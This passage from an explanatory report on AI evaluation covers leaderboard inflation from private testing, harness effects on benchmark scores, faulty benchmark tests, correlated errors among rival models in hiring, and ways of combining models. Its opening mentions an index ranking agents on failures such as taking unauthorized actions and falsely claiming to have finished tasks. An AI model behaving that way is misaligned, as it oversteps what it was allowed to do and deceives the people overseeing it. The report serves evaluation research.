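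Preference votes are also weak evidence of safety, because users can't see every way an answer might be harmful or false. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions of models working as agents to rank them on failures such as taking unauthorized actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### Publishing the best of many private tests

Arena lets providers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results privately. Suppose a provider tests 20 equally good variants of a model, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so it typically misses the true score by about that much. Some variants will score too high by chance. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so if the provider publishes only the highest score, it will be about 19 points too high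 on average. This would raise the model's predicted success rate against an equally good rival from 50% to 52.7%. The difference is small for users, but it can move the model up several places where many models have similar scores.

If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error, the highest measured score among the 20 will be about 26 points above the average variant. On average, half of this lead is real and the rest is luck.

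In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how providers used private testing. They combined several datasets covering two million comparisons and 243 models. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. They found none from academic groups. Several of them work at Cohere, whose own models appear on Arena, and the paper discloses this.

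Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points each. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The gap is ordinary statistical noise, as Arena pointed out in its reply, but a provider that publishes the higher score still benefits. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap probably includes a real difference in how much users liked them.

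The main dispute was about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how different the variants were assumed to be. It estimated an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5. The margins for Cohere's small model imply a standard error of about 11. With standard errors in that range, publishing the best score from Meta's 27 variants would have inflated it by 10 to 22 points if the variants had been equally good. The larger simulated gains require variants that differ in quality, in which case much of the gain is a real improvement, at least as judged by Arena's voters.

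Arena also argued that the inflation fades as new users vote. It does, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. A model with 2,000 votes from its private test and 2,000 cast after its release still has half of the original inflation.

### Other advantages, and what Arena changed

Private tests also give providers data, because Arena shares users' conversations with them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%. One reason was that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the smaller company Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better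 experience, and that any provider may run private tests.

To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a language model as the judge, which has its own biases, so the result doesn't show how much a score based on human votes would rise. But it is good evidence that a provider can train a model for the kind of request that Arena's users make without improving it much elsewhere.

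Meta entered Arena's leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the public version as a separate entry.

In September 2025 LMArena (2025) began marking scores based on votes from private tests as preliminary until enough people had voted after the model's release. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), added conditions for models offered on the site before general release. The provider must confirm in writing that the model it releases will be identical, and must keep it available for at least 30 days. The table compares the five changes that Singh and colleagues requested with the later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

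| Requested in April 2025 | Rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives private results only to the provider, which may withdraw a model during the test |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at once | Providers may test several variants, within Arena's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | The rules on removal don't distinguish between them |
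| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Arena keeps a public list |

A provider can therefore still test many variants and release the one with the best score. The preliminary mark warns readers about the inflation but does not remove it. Arena also has a commercial interest that the organisers of the epidemic hubs did not. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluation services to companies, including makers of the models it ranks, as LMArena (2025) announced.

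### Ranking a model together with its software

A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

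| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra did far better, and cost less, with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

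OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for this kind of change two months earlier. It reports that the official harness threw away the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while cutting its output to about a sixth.

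ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers get, since ChatGPT and the company's coding product use the same two settings. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

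Arena's changelog similarly lists some models with the name of OpenAI's coding harness, and many with a reasoning setting. A company that connects the same model to its own software may get quite different results from those on the leaderboard.

### Faults in a shared test

Tests with fixed answers don't depend on users' tastes, but the answers can be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real faults in open-source software, and a set of tests checks each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

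These faults can distort the ranking as well as the scores. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that requires details of that fix, while a model that writes a different correct solution fails. Near the top of the leaderboard, where models have solved most of the sound problems, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the test. OpenAI, which competes on this test and so had an interest in the outcome, concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well, even for OpenAI's own models.

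### A new leader about every seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead had changed hands 17 times by mid-2026 and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

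Some of these changes may not reflect real differences between neighbouring models. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The next models to take the lead were Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) and then o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Each interval overlaps the next, but those of o1 and o3 do not overlap. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points every seven weeks, while the intervals for these three models are 3 to 5 points wide. The index therefore shows progress over half a year much more reliably than it identifies the best model in a given month.

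The most effective model for a buyer is the one that does best on the buyer's own tasks and software at an acceptable price. A company that takes three months to choose and install a model will probably not be using the top-ranked model by the time it finishes. It may lose little, because three months of progress is only about 3.5 points on the index, and a general index can't show whether those points matter for the company's work.

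A private test is a better guide than a public leaderboard if it is large enough. Suppose a law firm tries two models on 200 of its past questions with known answers. Both models succeed or both fail on 180 of them, and the first model wins 14 of the other 20. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. With 500 questions and a split of 35 to 15, that chance falls below 1%. The firm can reuse the questions whenever a new model appears, as long as it keeps them private and does not use them to adjust its software.

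### Contests that merge the entries

A leaderboard puts one model first even if others are better at part of the task. Competitors often get around this by combining models themselves. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that ensembles won at least five of eight recent prize contests on the competition site Kaggle for which the winning models were published. The paper also tests a contest that builds an ensemble as it runs.

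All the teams try to improve one shared model. A team submits a rule that picks out a group of cases, together with a model for that group. The organisers test the pair on hidden data and accept it if

share of cases in the group × reduction in average error within the group

exceeds a threshold. Suppose the shared model has an average squared error of 400 for people who work in warehouses, and they make up 10% of the data. A team that reduces this to 300 lowers the overall error by 0.1 × 100 = 10. From then on, the shared model uses the new entry for warehouse workers and its earlier version for everyone else. The team doesn't need a good model for the whole population.

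Groups can overlap, so an entry that helps women in general might make predictions worse for older women, whom an earlier entry had helped. After each update, the system checks every earlier group, and if the error for one has risen, it sends that group's cases back to the version that handled them best. The process is also guaranteed to end, because every accepted change lowers the overall error by more than the threshold. If error is measured from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.01, there can be at most 100 changes.

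Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the contest with 139 students in 45 teams, who had about a month to predict the incomes of people in the southern United States from census data. Eleven teams made 20 accepted updates in total. The shared model's squared error on new cases was 17,010.49, about 0.01% lower than the 17,012.32 of the best team's own model. Even this comparison favours the shared model, because it started from a fairly accurate model built by the course staff, while each team's own model started from a very crude one.

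The shared model and the best teams' models made substantially different predictions, although their total errors were almost the same. Averaging their predictions could have reduced the error. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, if two models' predictions differ by *d* on a case, the squared error of their average is *d*²/4 lower than the mean of their two squared errors. The typical error here was about 130, and a typical difference of 2 between the shared model's predictions and the best team's would have been enough for their average to beat both. Globus-Harris and colleagues did not report such an average.

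Repeated submissions cause much the same problem in this contest as private tests do on Arena. One team automated its entries and sent 3,137 of the 6,914 submissions, which blocked the queue for everyone else. With so many attempts, some entries can pass by fitting chance features of the hidden data. When Globus-Harris and colleagues reran the contest with a lower threshold, the shared model overfit in this way, but a higher threshold rejected useful changes. They recommend a daily limit on submissions.

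## How alike rival language models are, and what that means in hiring

A leaderboard shows how many questions each model gets right, but not whether rival models get the same questions wrong. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, and to job applicants when several employers screen CVs with different models. Researchers call it a *monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar decisions.

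### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' mistakes using their recorded answers from two leaderboards. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face covers 349 models, mostly free to download, and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard covers 71 models, many of them commercial, and 14,042 questions.

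Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, which leaves out agreement on right answers. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picking. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of Helm pairs agreed more often than chance.

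The measure shows how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't show how often both are wrong, which is what the effective number of independent models depends on. When three of five models are wrong, the two that are right can still win a vote if the other three each choose a different answer, but they lose if those three choose the same one.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on wrong answers. The last row of the table is the sum of their separate estimates for accuracy.

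| Increase in agreement, in percentage points | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the company in how similar two models' errors were. A buyer who pairs the two best models from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected. But accurate models make fewer errors, and those may fall mostly on questions with one very tempting wrong answer or a mistaken official answer.

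Different company names also don't guarantee that two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. Agreement this close suggests either an undisclosed link or an error in the records.

Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third, two models that err independently will agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), not much less than the 60% on Helm.

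In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much models' errors overlap after correcting for wrong answers that tempt many models. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. Shared errors still averaged roughly 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, depending on how similar the two models' writing was. But the correction uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining overlap may come from both models failing on hard questions.

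They also tried to predict which pairs would fail together without using any test questions. They took the models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and compressed them separately and in pairs with an ordinary file-compression method. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share many patterns. Pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relation was negative on all ten sets of questions, but clearly different from zero on only four. It is too weak to replace a direct test of two models' errors, though it could help someone choose which pairs to test.

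### Answers with no single right version

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 requests, such as writing a motto or an advertisement. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, so that similar answers would score close to 1. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Some also shared wording, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases.

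Answers to unrelated requests have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request score higher partly because they share a topic, as any two descriptions of phone cases would. To account for this, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as strong repetition. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of their similarity.

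The original study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied.

Jiang and colleagues did not collect answers from people, who may also write about rivers. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, did compare language models with people, and found that the models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

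### What might make rival models alike

People commonly give three explanations for why rival models are alike. Companies may train on much the same public text. Their *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like, may reward the same style and opinions. Companies may also train on text that rivals' models wrote, either deliberately or because so much of it is now online.

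Nobody has separated these causes for the leading commercial models, because the companies keep their training details secret. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination by other models' text as causes, but tested neither. The effect Kim and colleagues found for models from the same company doesn't identify the cause, because such models can share data, staff and post-training.

Among explanations for why rival models are alike, shared data has the most support from evidence on other kinds of model. The seven Italian groups that built lung-tumour models from the same patients' scans used different methods, but their models' scores were highly correlated. As evidence for post-training as a cause, Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, in which a single model's answers varied less after training on human feedback. This result doesn't show that rival models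 become more alike.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, directly tested training on other models' text, though only with small models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of one model, and each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. They pooled and shuffled this new text, gave each copy an equal share to train on, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored the models on how well they predicted text from the original source.

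A single model trained on all the data did best at first, but its predictions soon worsened. Over the full ten rounds, the group of four models had the best average score. The group of 16 started badly because each model had little data, but it then improved. So training on pooled output does less damage when the models start from different data. The experiment measured the models' quality but not whether they came to share mistakes, so the link between rivals' text and shared errors remains untested.

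### What independence should look like

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by Nikhil Garg, one of Kim's co-authors, re-examines the same leaderboards. It argues that models can be said to agree too much only after someone decides how much agreement to expect from independent models.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so an analyst who knows only that figure would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. The real figure is 82% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, or 66% overall. The extra 8 percentage points come entirely from the difference in difficulty, which is also why Eckhardt and Lee's separate programmers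 fail together on hard inputs.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing called *item response theory*. It gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ),

where *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ reflects how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer fits these values to the answers. Any correlation left over is agreement that ability and difficulty don't explain. On Helm, most of the apparent excess disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

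This doesn't prove that Helm's models are independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, although these models probably share data and design. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions OpenAI's models missed. The same thing happened with 40 closely related models that they had trained to predict people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can make any set of answers look independent.

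They therefore leave the question open for Helm, but conclude that some monoculture exists in the more varied Hugging Face collection. Its models fell into two groups, which corresponded more closely to developer and model family than to skill at particular subjects.

The choice of baseline makes no difference to an applicant whom every employer's model underrates. That person gets no interview, whether the models learned from the same data or the CV was hard to judge. But the baseline matters when choosing a remedy, because a model trained differently might correct errors that come from shared training but would probably struggle with a CV that is hard for every model.

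### Rejected by every employer

Suppose five employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 3% of applicants (0.5⁵) are rejected by all five. If the employers all use one model in the same way, 50% are.

Rival models would fall somewhere in between. Suppose each employer's score is the sum of a part common to all five and a private part, all independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, and employers reject anyone with a score below zero. One applicant in six, or about 17%, then fails at all five. This happens when the common part is too low for any of the five private parts to make up for it. In other words, the common part with its sign reversed is larger than all five private parts. These six values have the same distribution, so the chance that this one is the largest is 1/6.

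Kim and colleagues estimated the share of applicants who would get no interviews if employers screened them with real language models. They had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each employer interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When each employer used a different model, about 20% still got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, since every employer in the simulation was filling the same kind of job.

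In another simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, each at a different employer. Kim and colleagues rated some of the CVs themselves to see whether the best candidates were hired. Among the settings that used language models, sharing one model gave the worst results, and using recent models from five different companies gave the best. The recent models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

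Applicants who found jobs did better on average when employers shared one model, because the same people got offers everywhere and could choose their favourite employer. That average excludes everyone who got no job. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times when employers chose at random. This helps people who lack the time or money to apply to many employers.

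### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a simple model to show that employers as a group can also lose from sharing an algorithm. Two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next candidate on the same list, which has the same errors. A separate evaluator would give it a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates.

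The effect appears with just three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Suppose each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.

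| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, instead of the 1.241 each would get if both used their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under this ranking model, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm has the same effect.

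The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it depends on the algorithm being only slightly better. If the algorithm ranked the best candidate first 61% of the time, both firms would do better by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4% and, with three firms, a fall in average quality from 0.552 to 0.551. In another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference.

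Later work finds a limit to how bad the result can be when firms are free to choose. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, report a proof that firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible total quality, and usually come much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes, for a similar hiring market, that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. Both results assume that firms can judge how accurate the alternatives are, which is difficult for an employer that never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

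### Do shared algorithms leave more people without jobs?

Raghavan, who helped to identify this problem, now argues with the philosopher Brian Hedden that most objections to monoculture are weak. Their main reply to the objection about exclusion is that the number of jobs limits how many people get one. If 100 people apply for 50 jobs, 50 will go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm.

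This changes the meaning of the five-employer example. Suppose there are 100 applicants and each employer has ten jobs. With independent decisions, about 97 applicants are acceptable to at least one employer, but only 50 can be hired. With a shared model, 50 are acceptable and all of them are hired, so unemployment is the same. The drop from 50% to 3% is in the share of applicants whom every employer rejects, and unemployment would fall that much only if there were 97 jobs.

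The reply depends on employers filling their jobs. Suppose each employer has 15 jobs and would rather leave one empty than hire someone its model rejects. With the shared model, only 50 applicants are acceptable, so 25 of the 75 jobs stay empty. With independent decisions, the employers could probably fill all 75. Hedden and Raghavan answer that such an example assumes more jobs under one system than under the other, and that nobody has evidence of a large difference in real unemployment. Employers with empty jobs might also lower their standards. Their argument is sound for a fixed number of jobs, but it doesn't cover decisions without a quota. They give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

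They also point out that separate algorithms can exclude people in less obvious ways. An applicant whom all five employers rank second may get no job if each employer has a different favourite. A shared algorithm that is extremely biased against some group could shut out the whole group, and separate algorithms make this less likely if each is biased against a different group. But if no algorithm is that biased, separate algorithms could still shut out a whole group by chance, which a shared one can't. Bias in a single algorithm is also easier to trace.

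The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most convincing is that a shared system can get stuck on an early mistake. If the first few hires of a good type of candidate do badly, a shared system that always picks whoever looks best will stop choosing that type and never get the data that would correct its mistake. Separate systems each have their own chance of a better start. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, groups that learned separately identified the better of two options more often than one group that shared everything. Real platforms reduce this problem by deliberately trying some options that look worse.

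### Proposed remedies

If employers who share a ranking all pursue the same top candidates, most will fail to hire them. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that total welfare can improve greatly when firms take this competition into account instead of simply following the algorithm.

Some randomness would also help. Kathleen Creel, a critic to whom Hedden and Raghavan respond, favours adding it to CV screening. In the five-employer example, suppose each employer interviews its own random 10% of the applicants whom the shared model rejects. The share of applicants rejected by all five falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30%. Each employer has to interview 10% more people, and many of the extra interviewees may be unsuitable.

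Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the employers' separate algorithms into one ensemble that everybody uses. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared average of all the firms' estimates led to the best hires. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. The simulations assume that the firms' errors are independent, but Kim and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption for language models. An ensemble also saves little work if every employer still has to produce its own estimate.

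Auditors could check for shared errors as well. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms use the same or similar algorithms. They recommend that leaderboards track how often models' errors coincide, since the answers needed to do this are already recorded.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether training on one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on what causes the failures. If 30% of random seeds produce a model that misjudges a certain applicant, five models trained on the same dataset with independently chosen seeds will all misjudge her only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. But if the dataset contains nobody like her, all five may fail together whatever their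 seeds.

New seeds provably help with *replicable* learning methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples of data if the seed is the same. The models' mistakes then depend mainly on the seed, so the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially as models with new seeds are added. The benefit may be much smaller in ordinary language model training, since a new seed added little to the effective number of models in Hossain and colleagues' pool.

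Cohen and colleagues prove that when the data are the problem, in the worst case only more data will help. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual career history. A training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more.

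## Combining language models to get better answers

Rival models make many of the same mistakes, so asking several of them the same question helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. The result also depends on how their answers are combined.

### Four ways to combine models

Suppose a tax adviser has accounts with five providers and wants a good answer to each client's question.

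With *voting*, she sends the question to all five models and uses the most common answer. She pays for five answers every time. The answers also have to be easy to compare, such as numbers or choices from a list.

In *routing*, a program called a router predicts which model is most likely to answer a question correctly and sends the question only to that model. Just one model has to generate an answer, but the router has to choose before there are any answers to compare.

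With *escalation*, also called a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a stronger, more expensive one takes over if the first answer seems uncertain. One way to check is to ask the cheap model the same question five times and see whether its answers agree.

With *mixture-of-agents*, several models each write a draft, and another model reads all the drafts and writes a new answer. Some versions add layers in which several models write second drafts based on the first ones. The method suits long answers, which can't be combined by majority vote, and the final answer may differ from every draft.

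Wang and colleagues introduced mixture-of-agents in 2024, in which several models draft answers and a model combines the drafts. The following year, Li and colleagues tested whether the drafts need to come from different models. In their version, Self-MoA, one strong model writes all the drafts. Self-MoA often did better than a mixture of models. Mixing models makes the drafts more varied, but it also brings in worse ones.

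Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, made a similar comparison using models of roughly equal accuracy. Combining three answers from different models beat combining three from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On mathematics problems the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Using different models therefore seems to help a little if they are nearly as good as the best one.

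### The highest accuracy that selection can reach

Voting, routing and escalation all end with an answer that one of the models gave. If every model is wrong on a question, the final answer is wrong too, whatever the method. Accuracy therefore can't exceed

1 − co-failure rate.

A perfect selector, which finds a right answer whenever at least one model gives one, would reach this ceiling exactly. It would correct all the best single model's errors except those that every other model shares, so

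largest possible gain = error rate of the best single model − co-failure rate.

The ceiling was already known from older work on combining classifiers. Chen measured it for 67 language models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models that anyone can download. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model failed on 16.4%, so choosing the best model for each problem could have raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. In a smaller test of 18 models on 63 programming problems, all the models failed on the same five (7.9%).

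Anyone with a set of graded questions can do this calculation before building a router or paying for a vote, and can skip both if the largest possible gain is too small to justify the cost.

Every model may have been marked wrong on some of the 17 mathematics problems because the official answer was wrong or the grading program misread the models' answers. An earlier grading program in the same study had understated one model's accuracy by 26 points. With only 17 problems, correcting even a few such errors would noticeably lower the co-failure rate.

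### Why pairwise correlation doesn't reveal the co-failure rate

Researchers usually describe how similar models' errors are by comparing two models at a time. Chen shows that no such comparison can determine how often a pool of three or more models fails together. The hypothetical example below has two pools of three models, each tested on 1,000 questions.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that no model gets wrong | 520 | 480 |
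| Questions that exactly one model gets wrong | 360 | 480 |
| Questions that exactly two models get wrong | 120 | 0 |
| Questions that all three get wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Errors of each model | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that each pair shares | 40 | 40 |
| Highest accuracy that selection can reach | 100% | 96% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 88% | 96% |

In both pools, each model is wrong on 20% of questions and each pair is wrong together on 4%, as often as independent models would be. The correlation between any two models' errors is therefore zero. But the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, is zero in pool A and 4% in pool B, so pool B has the lower ceiling even though its vote is more accurate.

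Estimates based on pairs understated the co-failure rate on the mathematics problems. Chen used the same kind of hidden-score model as Turkmen and colleagues, fitted to the correlations between pairs. It predicted a rate of 2.1%, but the measured rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4 times).

The gap was absent for pairs of language models and grew as the pool got larger. In the hidden-score model, each language model has its own chance of answering even a hard question correctly, so at least one in a large enough pool usually will. The real questions seem to have included some that no language model in the pool could answer.

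### When guessing raises the ceiling

On each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models was right. This suggests that always selecting a correct model's answer could score 100%, but with so many models, lucky guesses alone could produce this result. If all 52 picked at random among four options, the chance that they would all miss a given question would be 0.75⁵², or about 3 in 10 million.

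Chen also gave models these questions without the options. All the models failed on the same ten of the 79 questions that a panel of five language models fully graded, a co-failure rate of 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). With the options, the rate had been close to zero. The ceiling on multiple-choice tests is therefore a poor measure of what the models collectively know.

### Routers and escalation in practice

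The best single model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, against a ceiling of 94.8%, so even there much improvement was possible. The difficulty is finding the right answer among the wrong ones.

Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models and a mixture of 480 fairly easy questions. The best single model answered 92.3% correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so a perfect router could have gained 4.4 points. A router based on the words in the question gained about 0.4 points, or 9% of what was possible, with a margin of error wide enough to include a loss. Two more sophisticated routers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth used GPT-5 mini, which read each question with a description of every model's strengths and sent every question to the best single model.

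Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question gives little indication of which model will be right when the best one is wrong. That is plausible, but the test was limited. A few hundred easy questions include few cases that could teach a router when to pass over the best model, and Chen didn't test routers on the full pool of 67. Even a router that doesn't improve accuracy can be worthwhile if it sends easy questions to cheap models.

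Escalation has an advantage over routing because it can use the cheap model's answers, as well as the question, to decide when to call the stronger model. Chen paired GPT-5 nano, which was right on 74.8% of questions, with Claude Opus 4.8, which was right on 92.1%. GPT-5 nano answered each question five times, and the question went to Opus if agreement among those answers fell below a threshold. On questions not used to set the threshold, this method was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions to Opus at the same cost.

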